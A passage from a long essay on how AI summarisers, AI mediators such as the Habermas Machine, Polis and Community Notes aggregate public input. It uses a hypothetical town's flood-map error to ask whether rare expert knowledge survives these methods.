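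For comparison, Mahajan replaced the official sentences with the responses of six randomly chosen participants and repeated this 2,000 times. Average coverage was 0.514 for the official education summary and 0.565 for the random responses, a shortfall of 9.1%. For the trust summary, it was 0.533 against 0.579, a shortfall of 8.0%. Both summaries scored about two standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores follow a bell curve, around 2% of random selections would score that low, which is weaker evidence than Mahajan's reported significance level (p < 0.001) implies.

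The comparison also favours the random responses. Each one combines a participant's answers to up to three questions, so it can cover more ground than a single sentence, and its style resembles other participants' writing. Mahajan notes that six random responses would not make a coherent policy document and uses them only as a diagnostic. They would rarely help the hydrologists either, because six random comments from the town would include one of theirs only about 3.5% of the time.

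#### Who was left out

The audit classes a person as excluded if her coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By that standard, the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust. But about 16% of the values in any bell curve fall that far below the average. An excellent summary could produce the same totals, because the cut-off rises with the scores. When Mahajan moved the cut-off to half a standard deviation below the average, the education figure became 31.8%, close to the 30.9% a bell curve would give. The totals are therefore almost no help in judging how good the summaries were.

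The differences between groups are more informative, because a bell curve alone would not put most of the low scores in a few clusters.

| Topic | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
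| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion was concentrated among people who expressed dissent and criticism. The clusters with the highest exclusion rates fit that description, but the summary excluded only about two of the 304 people in the cluster that was sceptical of AI in education. In the trust topic, exclusion also seems to have been low in the cluster labelled as scepticism about AI's trustworthiness, which had 415 members. The clusters with published rates account for about 412 of the topic's 422 excluded people. That leaves about ten for this cluster and one other, so at most 2% or 3% of its members were excluded. This may be because the official trust summary has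 a sentence about strong scepticism.

Half of the responses in the "Trust through transparency and regulation" cluster counted as excluded, even though the summary's opening sentence is about transparency. The label may be misleading, since an LLM wrote each cluster's label after reading ten typical responses, or the coverage score may be missing a real match. Either possibility is a reason to be cautious about using the labels' apparent meanings to explain the pattern.

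Coverage also varied with how people wrote. The shortest fifth of responses had coverage about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. The strongest predictor of low coverage was a response's distance from the centre of the person's cluster, and an unusual technical comment would probably be far from that centre. Among the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded on both, compared with about 54 expected if exclusion on one topic were unrelated to exclusion on the other. Writing style may therefore affect a person's coverage whatever the subject.

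The audit's other main finding, that the summaries contained only 13% and 18% of participants' key phrases, is harder to interpret. Most of the phrases in the summaries came from participants, and Mahajan describes the two results together as selective extraction rather than fair compression. But an accurate short summary would show the same pattern, because six sentences cannot hold most of more than 2,000 phrases.

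Mahajan acknowledges that low coverage is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion, because a summary can express a comment faithfully in more general terms. A comment can also score well when the summary omits or contradicts its specific content. A sentence about doubts over the flood map would probably give the hydrologists good scores without naming any streets. A sentence calling the map accurate might too, because embeddings often place texts on the same subject close together even when they disagree. In one case, the audit classed a sentence about education as endorsing a position opposed by the people whose comments were closest to that sentence.

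The audit also has no human-written summary of the same responses for comparison. People helped produce the official text, and a team without AI might have left out the same groups. The differences between clusters are good evidence of uneven coverage, but they don't show that AI caused it.

### Testing whether expert knowledge survives

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Mahajan measured expertise, and a coverage score counts well-founded and mistaken opinions equally. Testing whether summaries preserve expert knowledge would require comments whose accuracy the researchers already know.

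Researchers could invent a town, a flood plan and a map with a deliberate error, so that no LLM could have learned the answer in training. Hydrologists would study the invented data and write thirty comments explaining the error. The researchers would mix these with 4,970 ordinary comments and run the whole pipeline about 100 times, recording at each step whether the hydrologists' point was still included. If it was included in half of the runs, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

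A second set of runs would replace the hydrologists' comments with thirty claims that the town faked the map, similar in length, tone and confidence but without evidence. Comparing the two sets of runs would separate the effect of a comment being correct from the effect of few people making it. Further runs could change the number of experts, remove their job titles or their data, or tell the LLM to list every claim of factual error, however few people made it. A human team should summarise some of the same sets of comments, because the existing studies don't show whether people would do better.

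The researchers would give each summary to engineers who had not read the comments and ask them what they would check. The summary would pass if the engineers named the right streets. This test would replace measuring similarity, and it would catch the vague sentence about map accuracy, which could get a high coverage score.

A pipeline that kept the hydrologists' point in 80% of runs and the faked-map claim in 80% would preserve rare claims well but wouldn't help officials tell true ones from false ones. A pipeline that kept the hydrologists' point in 60% of runs and the faked-map claim in 10% would lose the real error more often but give officials fewer false leads. Which is better depends on how many claims the officials have time to check. In the driving-test consultation, the final lists averaged 64 rare points for each of six questions, or about 384 in total.

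## AI mediators that write group statements

An AI mediator drafts a statement on behalf of a group and asks the members to approve it, so a fact that only one member can judge needs support from people who can't judge it. By contrast, an official who finds a rare point in a summary of comments can act on it without the other commenters' agreement.

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

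### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine works with small groups, usually of five people, who spend about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. An LLM reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the *personalised reward model*, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
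4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce new drafts, and the members rank those too.

Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that people in earlier groups had rated highly, and the reward model on those people's rankings. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election was the part of the machine that contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

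Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If the results form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strongest chains of victories. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, so a draft containing a fact doesn't lose just because two others word the same fact differently.

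The members never read each other's opinions or critiques. A member's evidence reaches the others only if a draft includes it and that draft wins the simulated election.

### When one member knows the decisive fact

Suppose the town tries the machine on a group of one hydrologist and four residents, and asks whether it should build the flood wall as planned. The hydrologist has surveyed Mill Lane and knows that it would flood, although the map shows it as dry. The residents write about the cost and the riverside path. Three of the drafts are:

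- **Silent:** build the wall and keep the path open.
- **Vague:** the same, plus a sentence noting that some questions remain about the flood map.
- **Specific:** the same, plus a sentence explaining that Mill Lane would flood and asking the town to correct the map before it builds.

The table shows three possible sets of rankings, with each person's favourite first.

| Hydrologist | Two residents | Other two residents | Winner |
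|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, vague, silent | Silent, vague, specific | Silent, vague, specific | Silent |
| Specific, vague, silent | Vague, specific, silent | Silent, vague, specific | Vague |
| Specific, vague, silent | Specific, vague, silent | Silent, vague, specific | Specific |

If all four residents prefer the silent draft, it beats each of the others by four votes to one. If two of them share the hydrologist's ranking, the specific draft beats each of the others by three to two. The result in the middle row may be the most frustrating for her, because three of the five people want the statement to mention the map, but the vague draft, which names no street, beats the specific one by four to one.

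The hydrologist therefore needs two allies. Her certainty doesn't help, because a ranking records the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. But her allies don't have to understand hydrology. All three drafts give the residents what they asked for, so a slight preference for or against the extra sentence could decide whether the final statement includes the fact.

The reward model also has to predict those reactions from opinions that don't mention the map. If it wrongly predicts that the residents would rank the specific draft last, they may never get to see it or vote for it. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that participants could view and correct the model's predictions.

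If the draft that omits Mill Lane wins, the hydrologist can object during the critique stage and describe her survey. The new drafts are then more likely to include the fact, but a draft that includes it must still win both elections.

### Average approval or the least satisfied member

An earlier system took the strength of people's preferences into account. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had one model draft statements and another predict each member's approval. They then combined the predicted approvals into a single score. If a_i is the approval of member i, a positive number, and the group has n members, the score is

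W = ((1/n) × Σ a_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The setting α controls how much weight low approvals get. At zero, W is the average approval. As α grows, W approaches the approval of the least satisfied member. (At exactly 1 the formula doesn't work, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

Suppose each resident would rate the silent draft 6 out of 7 and the specific draft 4, while the hydrologist would rate them 1 and 7. The silent draft has the higher average (5.0 against 4.6), but the specific draft has the higher minimum (4 against 1). A rule that maximizes the least satisfied member's rating would therefore keep the fact about Mill Lane.

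But the rule would do the same for someone who is wrong, because it protects whoever is unhappiest, and unhappiness is a poor sign of expertise. If the hydrologist were replaced by a resident who thinks the town faked the map, he too might give the silent draft 1 point. A draft that accuses the town of fraud might get 7 from him and 2 from everyone else. It would beat the silent draft because its lowest score is 2, even though four of the five members strongly dislike it.

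Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between maximising average approval and maximising the lowest approval, perhaps because drafts written to suit everyone tend to do well on both. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of an LLM that had only received instructions. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. The statements therefore depended on what individuals wrote, but this test measured agreement, not whether the statements kept particular facts.

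Tessler and colleagues now favour rankings because averaging approvals assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Other researchers still focus on the least satisfied member. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. For each member, it measures how improbable a statement is according to an LLM prompted with that member's opinion, then scores the statement by the worst result in the group. This doesn't require anyone to rate the statement, but a person may not endorse a statement just because it is likely given her opinion.

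### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

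Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. This is good evidence that people like the machine's writing, but not that the machine preserves more of what a minority knows.

Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised drafts ignored the critiques. People preferred the drafts that used the critiques.

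The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, as if one group in five had moved from three–two to four–one and the rest had stayed the same. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When other participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, division didn't change.

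Opinion moved towards the initial majority in 29% to 32% of rounds and towards the minority in 20% to 26%. Either shift could be healthy on a question of value, but less division on a question of fact is good only if people move towards the right answer. Most of the questions in these rounds, such as whether to lower the voting age, have no answer that researchers could check.

The last test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. The statements received similar levels of endorsement. On five questions, the researchers found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change.

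Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, so people changed their minds without hearing new outside evidence. The researchers found no significant link between these changes and any slant in the machine's statements, but the test could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### Influence by headcount and influence by merit

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much influence minorities had on the wording. For each question, they wrote one text in favour and one against, such as texts for and against raising taxes, and converted both into embeddings. The line between the two embeddings gave them a scale from "against" to "for". They placed every opinion and statement on this scale and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. In simplified form,

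statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight w was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so minorities had roughly proportional influence at first and more than proportional influence after the critiques. If the majority's position is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority's is 0.2, the initial statement would be at 0.63 and the revised one at 0.58.

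That is fairly reassuring for questions of value, where equal influence per person is a reasonable standard. It is much less useful for the hydrologist, because the scale measures only whether a text is for or against a proposal. She may well support the wall, which would make her part of the majority. A statement in favour of the wall would then seem to represent her even if it left out Mill Lane.

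Headcount is also the wrong standard for a question of fact. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about which streets would flood, and each of the four residents is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the log-odds rule gives her 64% of the total weight, enough to outvote the other four. Headcount gives her 20%, which would rise to about 25% if critiques raised her influence by the same proportion as in the experiments. A resident who thinks the town faked the map would get the same increase.

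Compromise can also make a factual statement worse. If the hydrologist expects a metre of water in Mill Lane and the residents expect none, half a metre is a fair compromise, but nobody's evidence supports it.

### Adding better information

Tessler and colleagues (2026) say they designed the machine to combine opinions fairly and deliberately set aside the quality of information. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group with mistaken opinions may get a mistaken statement. The researchers propose several ways to improve what participants know.

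One remedy is expert testimony, which Ireland's Citizens' Assembly uses. It is the most direct, because it tells everyone a fact that only one member knew and so avoids the hidden-profile problem. But the town would have to invite someone who had checked the map independently. If it invited only the engineers who drew it, their testimony would probably make the residents more confident in the error.

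Another is an AI assistant that answers people's questions before the group begins, using vetted documents or a web search. It could also help people express themselves. The hydrologist might use it to explain her survey in words her neighbours could follow. However, the vetted documents would probably include the town's map, so the assistant might tell the residents that Mill Lane is dry.

Tessler and colleagues also suggest letting participants write notes that challenge factual claims or add context, like Community Notes on the social network X. AI could help them find sources, and a vote like the Habermas Machine's could decide which notes the whole group sees. The hydrologist could attach her survey to a note, but she would again need the approval of people who can't judge the survey. A note that an engineer could check should go to an engineer, even if few participants endorse it.

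The paper warns that efforts to improve deliberation could unfairly silence minority views. This could happen in the flood case, because the hydrologists contradict an official source. An assistant that corrects misinformation by comparing comments with official documents could treat the hydrologists the same way as the residents who think the town faked the map.

### A thousand people at a hundred tables

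The 2024 experiments used groups of up to five people. A newer LLM could read thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement for so many people would be short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether the LLM had made up some of the opinions behind it.

They therefore propose a hierarchy in which a town would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of the common ground at each table. It would then combine these statements in ten clusters of ten, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could read the statements at every level, so a hydrologist could see where her point had disappeared.

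Her point would have to survive three rounds. If its chance of surviving each round is q, its chance of reaching the final statement is q³. In the flood example, 0.6% of the commenters are hydrologists, or six in every 1,000. Suppose six hydrologists sit at tables in different clusters and their chances of success are independent. The chance that at least one cluster's statement includes the point is then 1 − (1 − q²)⁶, but the point must still survive the final round.

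| Chance of surviving each round | Known at one table | Known at six tables |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 90% |
| 50% | 13% | 41% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% |

The right-hand column may be too pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that several mentions of a fact are no more persuasive in the final round than one. Even so, a fact known at only one table would usually be lost unless it was very likely to survive each round.

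Nobody knows how often the fact would survive. At a table of ten, a draft that includes it needs six votes to beat one that doesn't, so a lone hydrologist needs five others to vote with her. In the next round, nine of the ten table statements might not mention Mill Lane, and a search for common ground tends to keep what most of them share. But the hydrologist is one of ten people at her table, whereas she would be one of 1,000 if a single statement covered everyone. Tessler and colleagues say the scheme still needs testing.

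### Agents that deliberate for people

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, tried a different way to involve more people. Their public website gives each user an AI agent, which interviews the user and keeps notes on her views. The agent can join discussions while she is away, write opinions and draft statements for her, and rank the other agents' drafts. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winning draft from these rankings.

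The researchers compared the site's winning statements with nine alternatives in ten discussions. One alternative was a single LLM that read all the opinions and was instructed to be specific. Two LLM judges estimated how often users would prefer each statement to one from an LLM with a basic prompt. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement.

| | Site's Schulze vote | Single LLM told to be specific |
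|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the basic statement, GPT judge | 62% | 26% |
| Preferred to the basic statement, Claude judge | 93% | 87% |
| Ease of acting on it (1 to 5), GPT judge | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Ease of acting on it (1 to 5), Claude judge | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be generic, while specific ones lose support. If so, including a sentence about Mill Lane would reduce support for a group statement. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. Being specific lowered support by 36 percentage points according to one judge and by only six according to the other. No users rated the statements in this comparison, so it is still unclear how much support a specific statement would lose among real people.

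The agents' opinions were also more alike when the agents worked from their notes than when they had just interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. As with simulated participants, the model's tendencies may replace unusual views. Users can correct their agents, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion, so a user might never notice if their agent left out Mill Lane.

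### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object that designing a machine to maximise agreement reflects a misunderstanding of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design is based on a misreading of Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks people must be open to agreement to have an honest discussion, but doesn't expect them to reach it. The machine, by contrast, fails if it doesn't produce an agreement. It also takes people's preferences largely as given and never lets participants question each other's reasons.

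Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an AI mediator produces. Henrik Skaug Sætra writes in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the 2024 experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. He asks whether the machine merely finds wording that people can accept while the underlying conflict remains.

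Tessler and colleagues reply that people can find common ground without fully agreeing. People can accept a statement for the purposes of a discussion without deeply believing it, and a statement can set out where the group agrees and where it still disagrees. They also see the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject.

This answers part of the objection. All five members of the flood group could endorse a statement that four of them support the wall as planned and one has survey evidence that Mill Lane would flood. That statement would preserve the fact without requiring anyone to believe it. But the machine selects statements for endorsement, and it has no rule that favours an accurate account of a disagreement over a pleasant statement that omits the disagreement.

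The objection that participants can't argue with each other is harder to answer. In the Wason card experiments, right answers spread through conversation, probably in part because people could show each other why those answers were right. The hydrologist can't respond to a resident's doubts about her survey if she never hears them. Tessler and colleagues found that reading other people's opinions left groups as divided as before, but those participants couldn't argue with each other either. Face-to-face groups often overlook what one member knows, so ordinary discussion might not keep her fact from being lost, but it would let her defend it.

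*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes an untested design that would meet some of these objections. Each statement would have to name unresolved conflicts, and each clause would link to the contributions behind it. The system would also penalize *erasure*, the omission of important critiques. The penalty for each critique would be its importance multiplied by one minus its similarity to the closest clause in the statement.

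Suppose the silent draft has a predicted endorsement of 0.80 and an erasure penalty of 0.8, while the specific draft has an endorsement of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.1. If the drafts are otherwise equal, the specific one scores higher once erasure is weighted more than about a fifth as heavily as endorsement. The weakness is that importance depends on how rare and distinctive a critique is and on whether participants flag it, so the faked-map claim could get as much protection as the survey.

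The proposal also gives participants a right to challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and human facilitators handle disputes that the system can't settle. If the group statement mentioned the map only vaguely, a hydrologist could use a challenge to ask that the statement name Mill Lane.

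## Choosing which comments represent a crowd

The town could avoid vague rewording by showing officials some of the original comments. If these include a comment from one of the hydrologists, officials will read the street names and evidence in her own words, which an AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine might soften to win agreement. But officials may have time to read only ten of the 5,000 comments, and most systems for choosing them rely on other people's votes.

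### Polis

Polis is open-source software for large online consultations. Governments that have used it include those of Taiwan, Finland and the UK. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. The software places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map, then divides them into two to five groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which Polis found five groups.

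Polis then highlights statements that divide the groups and statements that win support in all of them. Its developers call the second kind *group-informed consensus*, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Tessler and colleagues point out that tools like this work mainly from votes and make little use of what people write. Polis therefore can't detect that a statement reports an error in a map. The thirty hydrologists are also unlikely to form a group of their own, because they are few and probably disagree about the riverside path as much as everyone else does.

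Their statement might not reach many voters. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.5 million votes. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of the available statements. Across all such conversations, only 46% of the statements that participants submitted reached another voter, partly because moderators rejected many of them. The figure was 88% in the median conversation, and a few very large conversations pull the overall figure down, but a consultation with 5,000 participants would be one of the large ones.

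Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives some statements more weight than others:

weight = [(1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes so far, p is (passes + 1)/(S + 2), a is (agreements + 1)/(S + 2), and E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements more weight.

Suppose a hydrologist submits a statement that Mill Lane would flood. Polis records her as agreeing with it. If the next four people also agree, (1 − p) × a is 6/7 × 6/7, or 0.73. If they all disagree, it is 0.24, and if they all pass, it is 0.08. These values are then squared, so if E stays the same, the statement is 9 times less likely to come up next after four disagreements than after four agreements, and 81 times less likely after four passes. Residents who can't judge whether Mill Lane would flood should pass, but doing so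 could mean that few other people see the statement.

Moderators may add to this effect. The statements they rejected had drawn 6.7 percentage points more passes than comparable statements, but not clearly more disagreement. The weighting did not apply between March 2025 and July 2026, when a software bug gave every statement roughly the same chance of appearing, which would have helped the hydrologists.

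### Justified representation

Another approach is to choose comments so that every large enough group that agrees on a comment gets some representation. Voting theorists treat this as a committee election in which the comments are the candidates and each person approves some of them. With n people and k places, a selection satisfies *justified representation* if every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same comment includes at least one person who approves a selected comment.

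With ten places and 5,000 people, the threshold is 500. The thirty hydrologists have no guarantee unless at least 470 other people endorse their comment. To give them a guarantee without that support, the town would have to show officials 167 comments.

Even a large group can get very little representation. Suppose 600 people approve the comment about Mill Lane, but the selection leaves it out and includes a remark asking the town to keep residents informed. If 101 of the 600 approve that remark, at most 499 approve nothing in the selection, one short of the threshold of 500. The selection can therefore satisfy the rule without mentioning the map.

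This weakness matters in practice. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, with eight places to fill, one or two popular comments were typically enough to satisfy the rule. The organiser could fill the other six or seven however they liked.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter rule called *balanced justified representation*. It requires that everyone can be assigned to a selected comment, with roughly n/k people per comment, so that no group of n/k people who approve the same comment are all assigned to comments they don't approve. Suppose two people approve comments A and B, a third approves C and D, and three comments will be selected. Choosing A, C and D satisfies the ordinary rule, although two thirds of the people get only one third of the selection.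 The balanced rule excludes that selection because one of the first two people would have to be assigned to C or D, which neither approves.

The balanced rule would stop one bland comment from representing thousands of people, but several bland comments could still do so. If the 600 supporters of the Mill Lane comment also approve comments about cost and the riverside path, the town can assign them to those instead. Both rules treat a person as represented by any comment she approves, even if it includes none of the knowledge that only she has.

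Fish and colleagues also had an LLM write new statements instead of choosing among existing comments. The LLM drafts a statement intended to appeal to n/k people, and the procedure assigns it to the n/k people predicted to like it most. The procedure repeats this with the remaining people until it has k statements. This could help the hydrologists, because the LLM could combine their point with a popular one, for example in a statement that the town should keep the path open and recheck Mill Lane. But if a statement about the path alone would please the same 500 people just as much, the procedure does not favor the one that includes Mill Lane.

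### Comparing the selection rules

Hafid and colleagues compared several rules for selecting comments, using data from Remesh, a platform where people write an opinion and vote on a few other people's. The data covered six questions about protests, with 105 to 307 participants each. The researchers counted a person as unrepresented if she approved none of the selected comments. They focused on two controversial questions, on which five randomly chosen comments left more than 20% of people unrepresented.

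| Rule | What it favours | Typical result for small selections |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Popular comments | Represented people no better than random choice, with much repetition |
| Bridging | Comments whose lowest approval rate in any political group is high | Most agreement across groups, but more people unrepresented than under justified representation |
| Diversity | Comments that together resemble the full range of voting patterns | Best coverage of the range of opinion |
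| Justified representation, ordinary or balanced | Comments approved by large groups not yet represented | Few people unrepresented |
| Balanced rule plus diversity | As above, avoiding similar comments | Fewest people unrepresented with two or three comments |

The researchers devised the last rule themselves. It had an advantage mainly when selecting very few comments, and no rule was best on every measure. Each person had also voted on only a few comments, so most of the votes were Remesh's predictions. The researchers found similar results with complete votes from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, but each group there had only five comments to select from.

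The comparison didn't measure whether the comments were true. Even the diversity rule could overlook the hydrologists, because it compares comments by who approves them. If thirty hydrologists approve one comment and thirty other residents approve a comment claiming that the town faked the map, only 60 of 5,000 people vote differently on the two, so the rule would score them as 98.8% alike. If it selected the faked-map comment, it would count the hydrologists' comment as well covered.

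### Bridging in Community Notes

*Bridging* means ranking content by the approval it wins from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X, then called Twitter, adopted bridging in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Before that, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Meta's *Community Notes* also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past.

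Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which models each rating as

rating = baseline + note score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

"Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline reflects how generous raters are in general and this rater in particular. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It penalises large note scores more heavily than large viewpoints, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. X shows a note if its score is at least 0.40.

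For example, suppose a note has 100 ratings, 80 from people with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 from people with a viewpoint of −1. Everyone's baseline is 0.35, and the penalties are small enough to ignore.

| | Accurate note backed by one side | Note backed by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger side | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller side | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
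| Total helpful ratings | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note score | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Shown on X | No | Yes |

For the accurate note, the model must predict 1 on the larger side (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50) and 0 on the smaller side (0.35 + 0.15 − 0.50). It attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, so the note's score is only 0.15. More ratings in the same pattern would not raise the score.

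Bridging seems to improve on a simple vote. In a survey Wojcik and colleagues ran in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. They used that survey to choose the algorithm, so its result may overstate the benefit. A later survey with new notes found a 26% reduction.

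### Accurate notes and unseen notes

Notes that pass this test seem reliable, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. But that figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes stay hidden. Wojcik and colleagues set a high bar because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

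Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million Community Notes and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams but 9.0% for notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the published share had been broadly declining since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that some published notes later disappear, partly because a small group of people whose views differ from those of the earlier raters rate them negatively.

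X's algorithm places each rater on a single line that roughly matches left and right in politics. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Of the notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also showed little of this second division, but only 11.7% of those that showed the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and adding a second line to the model would not by itself have published them.

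This division could matter in the town because the hydrologists contradict an official map. Residents who trust the town might therefore reject the hydrologists' comment, while those who distrust the town might support both that comment and the claim that the map was faked. The hydrologists' comment could then fail even if people on the left and right rated it alike.

Speed matters on social media because a post may spread widely before a note appears. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a post's first helpful note took a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours to appear. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes added within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while notes added after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%. A town that consults for several weeks can wait longer for agreement.

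Alimohammadi and colleagues mainly studied how Community Notes judges its raters. In September 2022, Community Notes began to tie people's ability to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. The share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. This suggests that people conformed to protect their standing. However, X also relaxed its standard for a helpful note around the same time, so the rule may not explain every change.

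The researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings can be predicted from their viewpoint, how generously they rate and the note's general appeal. A consistent dissenter would keep her influence, and the method predicted future ratings better in their tests. But it might not help a hydrologist who votes like her neighbours on everything except flood maps. Her expertise would make her ratings less predictable and so reduce her influence, while someone who reliably backed every accusation against the town could keep his.

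### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them, and X has done this since September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since then. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same X posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked the AI notes helpful more often, yet X showed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, while the human notes had 51, and X's algorithm pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. When the researchers recalculated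 the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. A hydrologist who comments on the last day of a consultation could face the same disadvantage.

Li and Bakker measured approval, not accuracy. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review, describes a separate experiment in which LLMs wrote more accurate and balanced notes than people did.

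Miller and colleagues' AI writer goes further in aiming for approval. It learns from past ratings, discards drafts that it predicts will fail, and can delete a submitted note after as few as three ratings. In four weeks, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest of its four feeds but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them. This filtering saves volunteers' time and probably removes many bad notes, but it could also remove a correct note before anyone who understands the evidence has seen it.

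X is also testing notes that an AI revises in response to people's feedback. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this process. A hydrologist could supply evidence the AI had missed, although the revised note would still need broad approval.

### Can other people recognise the error?

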